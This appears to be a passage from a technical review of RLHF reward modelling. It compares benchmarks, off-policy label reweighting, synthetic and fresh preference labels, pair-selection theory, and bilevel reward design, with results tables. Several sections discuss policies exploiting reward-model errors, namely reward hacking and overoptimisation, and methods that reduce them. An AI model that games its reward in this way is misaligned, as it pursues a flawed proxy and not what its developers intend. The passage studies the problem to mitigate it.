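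Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier personalisation benchmarks. Each pair in the benchmark contains two good answers, only one of which meets the user's criteria. The best reward model they tested reached at most 76% accuracy in any subject area. Because they judge the trained policies by similar personal criteria, some of the agreement between benchmark scores and policy results comes from that overlap. The overlap is reasonable for a developer who cares about those criteria, but the results don't show that the benchmark would predict performance on anything else.

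### Limits of correlations across reward models

Most of these studies use a stand-in for the true reward, and the choice of stand-in affects the result. When Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a GPT judge, the overall trends were similar, but the best reward model changed for both Llama models and OLMo, the three policies whose full results can be compared this way. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model with the highest plain accuracy led to the lowest win rate under the GPT judge. The votes Frick and colleagues collected are closer to what developers want to know, but their cost limited the study to nine reward models.

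Small samples also make it hard to tell which measure is better. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the gain from harm-aware accuracy could be due to chance. Even that interval assumes the models are independent, but six of them belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

The training procedure also matters. Shang and colleagues rescaled the rewards in every batch and used the same KL penalty throughout, although they saw similar results with another policy-gradient algorithm. Malik and colleagues tried a variety of settings and reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. Their results show how good a policy a developer can get with careful tuning, but not whether performance declined later in training. A reward model that works well with tuning could easily fail with fixed settings.

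The hardest problem is that the reward models differ in many ways, including size, base model, training data and loss. Suppose larger reward models are more accurate and, for an unrelated reason, also train better policies. Accuracy would then correlate with policy performance even if raising a given model's accuracy did not improve the policy. Such differences can also hide a real benefit from accuracy, as the mismatch in base models may have done in the PPO experiments. These studies can help a developer choose among existing reward models, but they provide little evidence about which loss to use for a new one.

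### Comparison with control

Lambert and colleagues (2020) found a similar dependence on test data in control. Likelihood predicted reward better when measured on expert runs than on data from the whole state space, just as reward-model accuracy predicted the policy's performance better when measured on the prompts used for policy training than on RewardBench 2. In both fields, a test is more informative when it resembles the situations the policy will meet.

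The evidence from control is firmer, however. Lambert and colleagues compared thousands of models and got the actual reward from the simulator. Other control researchers changed little besides the loss, so they could attribute differences in return to it. Among the reward-model studies, only the matched comparisons by Lai and colleagues and by Jian and colleagues come close to that, and both also changed the form of the judgement or the information behind it.

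## Experiments that fit the reward model to the policy's current outputs

In control, distribution correction reweights recorded transitions to match the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the same idea to reward models by reweighting the original preference labels. Other researchers collect or synthesise labels on the policy's newer outputs. Either approach can shift the reward model's accuracy towards the policy's current outputs, but only labels from a judge can add information about which outputs people prefer.

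### Why a reward model goes out of date

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length. It has one parameter, $\theta$, and adds $\theta$ to the score for each step from short to medium to long. The true rewards are 0 for short answers, 1 for medium and 0 for long, and the starting policy writes 50% short answers, 45% medium and 5% long. Most comparisons between answers of different lengths pair a short answer with a medium one, and the medium answer usually wins, so Bradley–Terry training gives $\theta=0.56$.

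Training the policy on this reward model makes its answers longer. Once the policy writes 5% short answers, 45% medium and 50% long, most informative comparisons would be between medium and long answers, and the best fit would be $\theta=-0.56$. The old reward model still pushes the policy towards longer answers, although moving towards shorter ones would now raise the true reward.

More labels on the starting policy's outputs would not help, because 0.56 is already the fit for unlimited data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best fit on the starting policy's outputs and $\theta^*$ the best fit on the current policy's. If some reward model in the class matched the true reward exactly, it would be the best fit on both, but when none does (misspecification), $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ generally differ. A reward model trained on more and more old outputs then approaches $\theta^\circ$ instead of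 $\theta^*$, which makes it an *inconsistent* estimate of $\theta^*$. The policy gradient is generally inconsistent too, because it averages the reward model's scores over current outputs.

The target in this argument is the gradient under $\theta^*$, which may differ from the gradient of the true reward. In the example, a policy trained long enough on $\theta=-0.56$ would go past medium answers to short ones. The correction therefore has to be repeated as the policy changes, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that even then training may not reach the optimal policy.

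### Reweighting the old labels

Their method multiplies the loss on each labelled pair by an *importance weight*, which is how much likelier the current policy $\pi_i$ is to write that pair than the starting policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w(x,y_c,y_r)=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}$$

A judge's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so the probability of the label cancels out of the weight. Both policies are language models with known output probabilities, so the developer can compute the weight exactly. In control, the corresponding weight depends on how often a policy visits each state, which is harder to determine. In the length example, medium-long pairs get a weight of 10, short-medium pairs get 0.1, and short-long pairs get 1. With enough of the old labels, the weighted fit is exactly −0.56.

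Weighting the pairs increases variance, because a few pairs with large weights can dominate the loss. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$, so the same guarantee requires $W^2$ times as many labels. That is 100 times as many in the example, and text requires far more. If the tokens in two 106-token answers are on average 10% more likely under the current policy, the weight is about 600 million.

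They therefore limit the weights in two ways, by mixing the current policy into the denominator and by raising the whole ratio to a small power:

$$w_{\alpha}^{\eta}=\left(\frac{P_i}{\alpha P_1+(1-\alpha)P_i}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of the pair under the current and starting policies.

In principle the reward model needs refitting after every policy update. Since that would be too expensive, they work in rounds:

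1. Train the reward model on the original labels, with weights for the current policy. In the first round all the weights are 1.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled outputs.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
4. Reset the value function and the optimiser, then start the next round.

After each refit, the paper moves the reference to the latest policy, because the reward model should be most accurate near it. Refitting more often produced worse final policies. The paper suggests that this happens because the value function, which PPO uses to estimate how much better an output is than expected, is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

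### Results with reweighted labels

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method, with the full weights, on a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. With a fixed reward model, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the reward model became inaccurate. With the correction, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The reward model's small size makes this test favourable to the method, as it did in the control experiments.

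For language models, they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and to answer short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model served as the gold reward model. It labelled the pairs and judged how often each policy's output beat the reference answer in the dataset:

| Policy and task | No correction | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
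| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and every other row comes from a single run. The uncorrected runs used PPO, except for Pythia 6.9B, which used a related algorithm. The gains on summaries are large, and a further test with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge showed a similar gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%. The chatbot gains are only about three points. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, may be partly due to a weak baseline, because PPO did worse there than with the smaller Pythia model and worse than DPO, which reached 64.8%. The two extra rounds of reward-model training added only 19% to the running time.

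### How much the weights contributed

The full method differs from ordinary PPO in several ways at once, so Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the changes separately in single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
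| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The full method gained 12.1 points in three rounds, and moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9. The 4.2-point difference is not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.7 points for PPO in the main experiment.

The weights can hardly account for the rest. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the ratio in the brackets cannot exceed 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.0023, so no pair can gain more than 0.23% in weight, however much likelier it has become. A pair that has become a million times less likely loses about 1.4%. In the length example, weights this flat would leave $\theta$ at 0.56. They are flatter even than the geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios, which is roughly how Ackermann and colleagues describe the effect of an exponent of 0.001. For two answers of 106 tokens each, that mean would need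 an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005.

Stronger weights did not help either. In single two-round runs without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At an exponent of 0.03, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts about 1.5 times as much. If the reweighting caused the gains, win rates should tend to rise with the exponent.

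The language-model experiments don't include a run with an exponent of zero, which would retrain the reward model on the old labels with equal weights. That run might do just as well, because the policy has spent a whole round learning to exploit one reward model's errors, and a reward model retrained on the same data may not repeat all of them. Without that comparison, the results support the procedure as a whole but don't show whether importance weighting helps.

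Moving the reference loosens the KL penalty, because the policy can move a little further from its starting point in each round. Lowering $\beta$ in PPO also loosens the penalty, and it helped, but less than the full method. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that moving the reference leads training to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect its learned reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there.

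They argue that if two similar outputs get very different scores while the true reward changes only gradually, the reward model must be wrong about at least one of them. Policies at sharp peaks produce more such pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it applies to text only by analogy. The reward model can also be wrong in a flat region. They also found that directly penalising the size of the policy gradient worked better than the usual KL penalty. If they are right, much of the gain in the ablation came from changing how the policy searches, without any change to the reward model.

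### Synthetic labels on new outputs

Reweighting can't correct the reward model on outputs that are missing from the old dataset. One way to cover them without paying judges is to have a model label them. *West-of-N* (2024) describes the simplest version. The existing preference model labels pairs of outputs from the current policy, and a new reward model trains on the old and new pairs together.

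In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) instead base synthetic preference labels on agreement among outputs. They train a policy in the usual way, sample ten of its outputs for each instruction, and group those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the outputs, they mark its highest-scoring member as preferred over an output from another group. They then retrain the reward model on the human and synthetic labels, and train a new policy from the original starting point with the original KL reference.

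On AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 test instructions, this raised the win rate against a fixed older model from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human ones. The KL reference stayed fixed, so a change in it can't explain the gain. The labels were poor, though, agreeing with the simulated judge only 59% of the time. When the old reward model labelled the new pairs, agreement was 56% and the win rate was 48.9%. When the policy labelled them, agreement was 52% and the win rate fell slightly, to 46.0%. The win rates follow the same order as label agreement, as expected, but with 805 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

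Agreement between outputs is a reasonable sign of quality for factual questions, but less so for creative requests, where good answers differ and the threshold discards most prompts. The outputs that the synthetic labels marked as preferred were also longer, averaging 510 characters compared with 449 for rejected ones. PPO had already made outputs much longer, so retraining on these labels could reinforce a drift it was meant to correct. When Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama reimplemented the method, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings.

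Another option is to make the reward model less sensitive to where an output came from. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model on labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. A second network, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two domains. The reward model learns to predict the source labels while reducing that distance. They prove that the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus a multiple of the distance between the domains.

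Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese, close to the accuracy achieved with labels in the target language. The method was much less effective when the labels were on short argument fragments and the test was on whole student essays. The correlation with human grades rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while a reward model trained on graded essays reached 0.86. Translation largely preserves the reasons for preferring one answer to another, but a good essay needs qualities that a fragment can't show, so the reward model can learn to judge them only from new labels.

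These tests measured the reward model's accuracy and did not train policies. Applying the method to a policy's drift could also hide an exploit. If the policy has started to exploit a particular phrase, that phrase distinguishes new outputs from old ones, and the method trains the reward model to ignore such differences.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model so that the reward model can track the policy's drift. The paper reports significant gains with little extra computation.

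### New labels from a stronger judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected fresh labels in each of four rounds by having a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compare pairs of the latest policy's outputs for 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trained reward models had far fewer. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most variants the gains diminished after three rounds.

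Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Using only the latest labels, which fit the current policy most closely, did worse. This may be partly because the combined dataset is larger, with four times as many labels by the fourth round. But a reward model trained only on the latest labels may also stop giving low scores to earlier bad outputs, which would let the policy return to them. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the most robust choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The reweighting method also continues from the previous policy, and it has no new labels with which to detect overoptimisation.

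The clearest test of where to put labels comes from generative judges. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the labels. They trained three versions of the judge, which differed only in which model had written the solutions, then used each to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They tested the policies on five mathematics contests, where the untrained policy averaged 35.2:

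| Judge used to train the policy | Average of five contests | Average without HMMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained on the policy's own solutions | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| Trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on solutions by Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |

All three trained judges became more accurate on solutions like those they had trained on, but only the judge trained on the policy's own solutions led to a better policy than the untrained judge did. Because the recipe and the source of the labels were the same, the difference must come from whose solutions were labeled. However, the margin depends largely on one contest. Without that contest, the advantage over the untrained judge almost disappears, and the advantage over the other two trained judges shrinks to 1.3 points (last column, recalculated from the published scores).

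The solutions also came from the policy before its training began, so the experiment supports matching the judge to the starting policy but doesn't test refitting it as the policy changes. The judge has to be capable enough to learn from the labels. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own solutions, its accuracy barely improved, and the resulting policy averaged 37.8, compared with 38.8 when the judge was left untrained.

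None of these experiments fully separates the effect of new information in the labels from the effect of focusing the fit on the policy's current outputs. Separating them would require refitting the same reward model three ways in a single setup: on the old labels with equal weights, on the old labels with importance weights, and on the same number of new labels for current outputs.

### Choosing which pairs to label

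If new labels are worth paying for, a developer has to decide where to spend them. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows in theory that labels closer to the policy's own outputs can reduce the error from drift, but gives no rule for allocating them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive such a rule for DPO. They generate many outputs per prompt, which is cheap, then choose the pairs to label by their effect on the final policy. With $n$ labels, the policy's loss on the KL-regularised objective is, up to constant factors,

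$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how precisely a labelling plan $D$ determines each direction in the policy's parameters, and $\Sigma_D^\dagger$ is its inverse on the directions that comparisons can determine. The matrix $I$ describes how much an error in each direction changes the policy. A good plan therefore concentrates labels where uncertainty would change the policy most, which makes the data collection decision-aware. Han and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so a better way of fitting the same labels could improve the result by at most a constant factor.

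The best plan for choosing which pairs to label depends on the unknown optimal policy, so in practice the reference policy takes its place. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy gives 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Minimising the formula puts about 30% of the labels on pairs that include the rarest answer. Drawing pairs according to the policy's own probabilities puts 10% there and needs about 35% more labels for the same bound.

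In their simulations, sampling pairs according to the reference policy's probabilities did poorly and hardly improved with more labels, while their plan came close to the ideal one. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on about half of a public dataset of 160,800 pairs. When GPT-4.1 compared each policy's outputs with the dataset's preferred responses, policies trained on their selection won more often than policies trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

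Han and colleagues' result seems to conflict with labelling the policy's current outputs, but the two arguments rest on different assumptions. Han and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy, so any plan that covers every direction eventually finds it, and the choice of pairs affects only how many labels that takes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama assume misspecification, under which the choice of pairs changes what is learned even with unlimited labels. A real reward model is misspecified and has limited labels, so it needs some labels on rare outputs that training could make common, as well as labels on typical ones.

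*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the policy generates pairs of outputs for labelling during its training, so that the gradient of the preference loss lines up with the gradient of the true objective. This resembles the gradient matching of Abachi and colleagues, but *PILAF* works by choosing the data and leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so it needs only ordinary preference labels and no true reward scores.

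## Experiments that train the reward for its effect on the policy

A more direct approach is to adjust the reward model according to how well the resulting policy performs, as Nikishin and colleagues' optimal model design does for dynamics models.

The idea is older than RLHF. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto asked which reward a designer should give a learning agent so that the agent's behaviour best serves the designer's objective. Researchers now call this the *optimal reward problem*. The best reward need not be the designer's objective, because a limited agent may learn more from a different signal. In the earlier example of the stalled policy, scoring a mediocre output too low helped the policy find the best one. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two early ways of searching for such rewards. Niekum and colleagues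 (2010) evolved reward functions with genetic programming, and Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) learned an additional, "intrinsic" reward by differentiating through the agent's updates.

### The outer gradient

Let $\theta$ be the reward model's parameters and $\phi$ the policy's. The inner objective $J_\theta(\phi)$ is the KL-regularised objective with this reward model's scores, and the outer objective $F$ measures what the developer wants from the result. The bilevel problem is

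$$\max_\theta\;F\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\max_\phi J_\theta(\phi)$$

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, derive the outer gradient with the implicit function theorem. When inner training has finished, the policy's gradient is zero, and this holds for every reward model:

$$\nabla_\phi J_\theta\big(\phi^*(\theta)\big)=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ shows how the trained policy moves when the reward model changes:

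$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_\theta\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J_\theta$$

The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta F-\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}J_\theta\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_\theta\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi F$$

The part that takes the most compute is the inverse of the Hessian $\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}J_\theta$, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries and would take about 128 million terabytes to store at two bytes each. An iterative solver can avoid storing the matrix because it uses only the Hessian's product with one vector at a time. But it needs many of these products, and each is a noisy estimate from sampled outputs. The formula is also exact only if the policy has finished training on the current reward model.

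When a whole output counts as one action, the inverse has a simple form. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, work out how the optimal policy of an entropy-regularised problem changes with its reward, using first derivatives only. With a single step per episode and a KL penalty, their result becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\frac1\beta\Big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y'\sim\hat\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

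where $\hat\pi$ is the exact solution for the current scores. If $F$ is the KL-regularised objective computed with the true reward $r$, the earlier formula for correcting a single score extends to the reward model's parameters. For one prompt, the outer gradient is

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big(r(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y),\;\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

In the earlier example, the reward model can't tell sound confident answers from disastrous ones. The Bradley–Terry fit gives confident answers a score of 0.34, and with $\beta=1$ the outer gradient at that point is −0.37. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the score until it reaches −1.2, the average true reward. For language models the formula is only approximate, because a real policy only approximates $\hat\pi$. The formula also requires the true reward of the policy's outputs, and researchers have handled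 this requirement in very different ways.

### Preference fit on the policy's own behaviour

Chakraborty and colleagues use preference labels. Their outer objective is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of labels on pairs of trajectories that the trained policy itself generates:

$$F(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb E_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{label}\mid\tau_0,\tau_1)\big]$$

Earlier methods for control also collected labels on the current policy's behaviour, but they treated the dataset as fixed when they updated the reward model. The full gradient has another term, because changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the pairs that will need labels. The algorithm, A-PARL, takes several policy-gradient steps on the current reward, estimates the outer gradient at the resulting policy, updates the reward model and repeats.

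Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A simulated teacher labelled the pairs by their true reward, with some deliberate mistakes. The baselines were PEBBLE, which alternates between reward learning and policy training, and a version of PEBBLE that also uses unlabelled data. Averaged over five runs, A-PARL came close to the return of an agent trained on the true reward, and it needed up to 63% fewer samples. After 500,000 steps its robot could open the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck. The experiments compared whole algorithms, so they don't show how much of these gains came from the extra gradient term.

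Chakraborty and colleagues prove that A-PARL's average squared outer gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates under strong assumptions: exact derivatives, a unique best policy and a Hessian whose eigenvalues all stay away from zero. A tabular softmax policy violates the last assumption because adding the same amount to every logit leaves its probabilities unchanged, so one eigenvalue is always zero. The paper's formula for the Hessian also lacks a term. As a result, adding a constant to every reward changes the formula's value, even though this can't affect the curvature of the return.

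For language models, the choice of outer objective matters more than these technical problems. In the example with confident answers, PARL's objective is highest when those answers score about 0.33, which is almost the same as the ordinary fit and far from the −1.2 that the policy needs. Preference likelihood doesn't measure how bad the disasters are, even when it is computed on the policy's own outputs. Training the reward model can also raise this objective by making the policy produce more pairs whose labels are easy to predict.

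### Penalties in place of second derivatives

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, object that implicit differentiation assumes a well-behaved inner problem, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. They turn the two levels into one by letting the policy fall short of the best learned reward and charging it for the shortfall:

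$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;F(\theta,\phi)-\lambda\Big(\max_{\phi'}J_\theta(\phi')-J_\theta(\phi)\Big)$$

For a single prompt, the shortfall in brackets is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from $\hat\pi$, by the same identity that gave the cost of an imperfect policy. Its gradient with respect to the reward model is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

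This requires only first derivatives, averaged over the outputs of two policies. The penalty therefore raises the reward model's scores for the current policy's outputs and lowers them for the reward-maximising policy's outputs, until the two policies match.

Every update of the reward model requires a second policy, approximately optimal for the current scores, in addition to the policy $\pi_\phi$ that the method is adjusting. To guarantee a shortfall below $\delta$, $\lambda$ must be at least of order $1/\delta$, and a larger $\lambda$ requires smaller steps. Shen and colleagues also propose a penalty based on the Bellman update, for which a $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt\delta$ is enough. Their convergence proof assumes regularisation and smooth rewards and policies, but not a convex inner problem.

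The penalty method was compared with the original deep RLHF algorithm of Christiano and colleagues (2017) on three Atari games, using the game score to label each pair of clips. On Seaquest the two methods reached similar final scores, although the older one was less stable. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man the penalty method scored higher, with results comparable to those of an agent trained directly on the game score. Three games are too few to say how general the advantage is.

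Shen and colleagues also point out a connection to DPO. If the whole output is one action, the policy is tabular, and the regulariser is the KL divergence from a reference policy, then substituting the exact inner solution into the outer objective gives the DPO loss, except that the pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. For single-turn language tasks, DPO with fresh labels therefore provides most of what this bilevel formulation adds, with far less computation.

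### Data likelihood as the outer objective

Language models first learn by maximum likelihood on text, so one could also ask which reward would make policy-gradient training reproduce a dataset. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, pose this as a bilevel problem in which the recorded data take the place of labels. The inner policy outputs a prediction $\hat y$ and earns

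$$r_U(\hat y,y)=-(\hat y-y)^{\top}U(\hat y-y)$$

plus a bonus for entropy with weight $\lambda$. The outer problem chooses the matrix $U$ to maximise the likelihood of the data under the trained policy. For Gaussian data with noise covariance $\Sigma$ and a linear model, they prove that the unique solution is

$$U^*=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The reward should therefore penalise errors less in directions where the data are noisier.

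They also solved the outer problem by implicit differentiation on synthetic data, using conjugate gradients to avoid inverting the Hessian. With a neural network as the policy, 100 outer updates, each with 50 inner steps, brought the reward close to the theoretical optimum. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one adjustable parameter.

Next, Benechehab and colleagues trained dynamics models for the half-cheetah robot. On the dataset from a medium-quality policy, the results were:

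| Training | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Direct maximum likelihood | 4.59 | 0.73 |
| Policy gradient, fixed squared-distance reward | 2.41 | 7.96 |
| Policy gradient, reward from the bilevel solver | 2.31 | 2.32 |

Lower is better in both columns. The bilevel reward did much better than the fixed one on likelihood, which the outer problem maximises, but direct training did better still. The fixed reward already gave most of the improvement in squared error over direct training. In two classification tasks, a reward calculated from the data's covariance, without the bilevel solver, gave accuracies of 82.0% and 52.4%, compared with 79.8% and 48.6% for maximum likelihood. Benechehab and colleagues left language models to future work, along with how well a controller would perform with these dynamics models.

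### Learning from the outcomes of whole training runs

A developer can also avoid differentiating through policy training by treating the whole run as one random experiment. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) defines the outer objective by the policy that training returns rather than the optimal one. During training, the method replaces each reward with a random value that has the same mean. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.4 becomes 2 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise.

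The reward model then influences training only through the probabilities of these draws, which the algorithm knows. Multiplying the outer result by the sum of the draws' log-probability gradients gives an unbiased estimate of the indirect part of the outer gradient, without computing a Hessian or differentiating the policy updates. But a run that uses a million rewards adds up a million random terms, so the estimate is very noisy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Saxena and Aggarwal's bound on the number of samples grows as the eighth power of one over the error when both levels must be equally accurate, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. They suggest safe RLHF as an application, where the outer level would fit both a reward model and a model of safety costs.

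Cheng and colleagues instead put the randomness in the choice of reward, and tested the approach on language models. In their method, DERL, a *proposer* (a language model with 0.5 billion parameters) writes a short formula that combines four hand-coded signals. For agent tasks, the signals are whether the agent succeeded and how well it acted in the first, middle and last third of the episode. Each formula is used to train a separate policy. The proposer's reward is that policy's success rate, measured by automatic checks, on the 20% of training tasks held out for validation. After eight runs, a policy-gradient update makes the proposer more likely to write formulas like those that earned higher rewards.

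They tested the resulting rewards in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, using policies with 1.5 billion parameters. For mathematics they used a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table gives success rates on types of agent task missing from training, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark after training on its own problems:

| Reward | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | MATH |
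|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 29.7% | 10.9% | 59.1% |
| Average of the four signals | 30.5% | 18.0% | 54.9% |
| RLVMR, a hand-designed reward | 56.3% | 26.5% | not tested |
| DERL, one formula | 65.0% | 30.1% | 60.5% |
| DERL, a new formula in each round | 76.4% | 31.3% | 60.9% |

The gains on agent tasks are large, especially compared with simple averaging of the same signals. In mathematics, checking the final answer already gives a reliable reward, which left less room for improvement.

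Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer matters by giving three proposers the same number of trials on GSM8K. The best formula from the trained proposer led to 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for GPT-4o and 76.5% for random search. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8%. GPT-4o had the previous scores in its prompt but was not trained on them.

Much of what the proposer learned was to stop writing formulas that fail. In one ALFWorld run, the average validation score of its eight formulas rose from 0.44 in the first batch to 0.87 in the fourth, but the best formula's score barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.898. That difference is smaller than the spread among three policies trained with the same formula, which scored 0.875, 0.879 and 0.893. In this run, keeping the best of the first eight formulas would have worked about as well as continuing to the fourth batch.

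The computation required also limits the approach. Finding a single formula took 40 to 128 policy-training runs, although the version that changes formulas between rounds used only as much computation as eight full runs. Each run returns one noisy number, which can be enough to choose a few coefficients, but a reward model with billions of parameters would need either an outer gradient like PARL's or many more runs. DERL also depends on tasks with automatic success checks, where developers have the least need for a preference reward model.

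### Pretraining the value estimate

While the policy trains, PPO's value function, or *critic*, normally uses the reward model's scores to learn how promising each partial answer is. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a value model directly on the labelled data, without a reward model. Their method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), then freezes the value model and trains the policy against it.

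DVPO trains the quantity that the policy update uses, so it is closer to value-aware learning than an ordinary reward model is. It is not a bilevel method, because it has no outer objective that depends on the trained policy. Its value model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its values for consecutive partial answers, with the final score as the target at the end. The scores came from UltraFeedback in most of the experiments with base models, and from an existing reward model in those with models that already followed instructions.

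Huang and colleagues tested policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Language models judged the results on three chat benchmarks, and for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B the scores were:

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.90 | 20.6 | 34.4 |
| PPO | 7.55 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| GRPO | 7.53 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| DPO | 7.01 | 32.6 | 40.3 |
| ReMax | 7.62 | 30.8 | 36.0 |
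| DVPO | 7.72 | 39.2 | 42.6 |

GRPO and ReMax are policy-gradient methods without a critic. DVPO scored highest on all three benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues report that it cut memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%. When training started from the base version of the same model, however, DVPO and PPO were almost level on Arena-Hard, at 11.8 and 11.7.

Huang and colleagues argue that freezing the value model loses nothing, because a critic trained on a fixed reward model receives no new preference data. The critic does, however, learn how the current policy tends to finish its answers. A half-written proof that uses a difficult method has a high value if the policy can complete it and a low value if it can't. They partly allow for this by giving the value model sample answers from the policy. But their equivalence proof assumes that the frozen model approximates the current policy's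 values as well as the critic does, and this assumption could fail as the policy changes. They acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail in such conditions and suggest periodically refreshing the value model with new labels.

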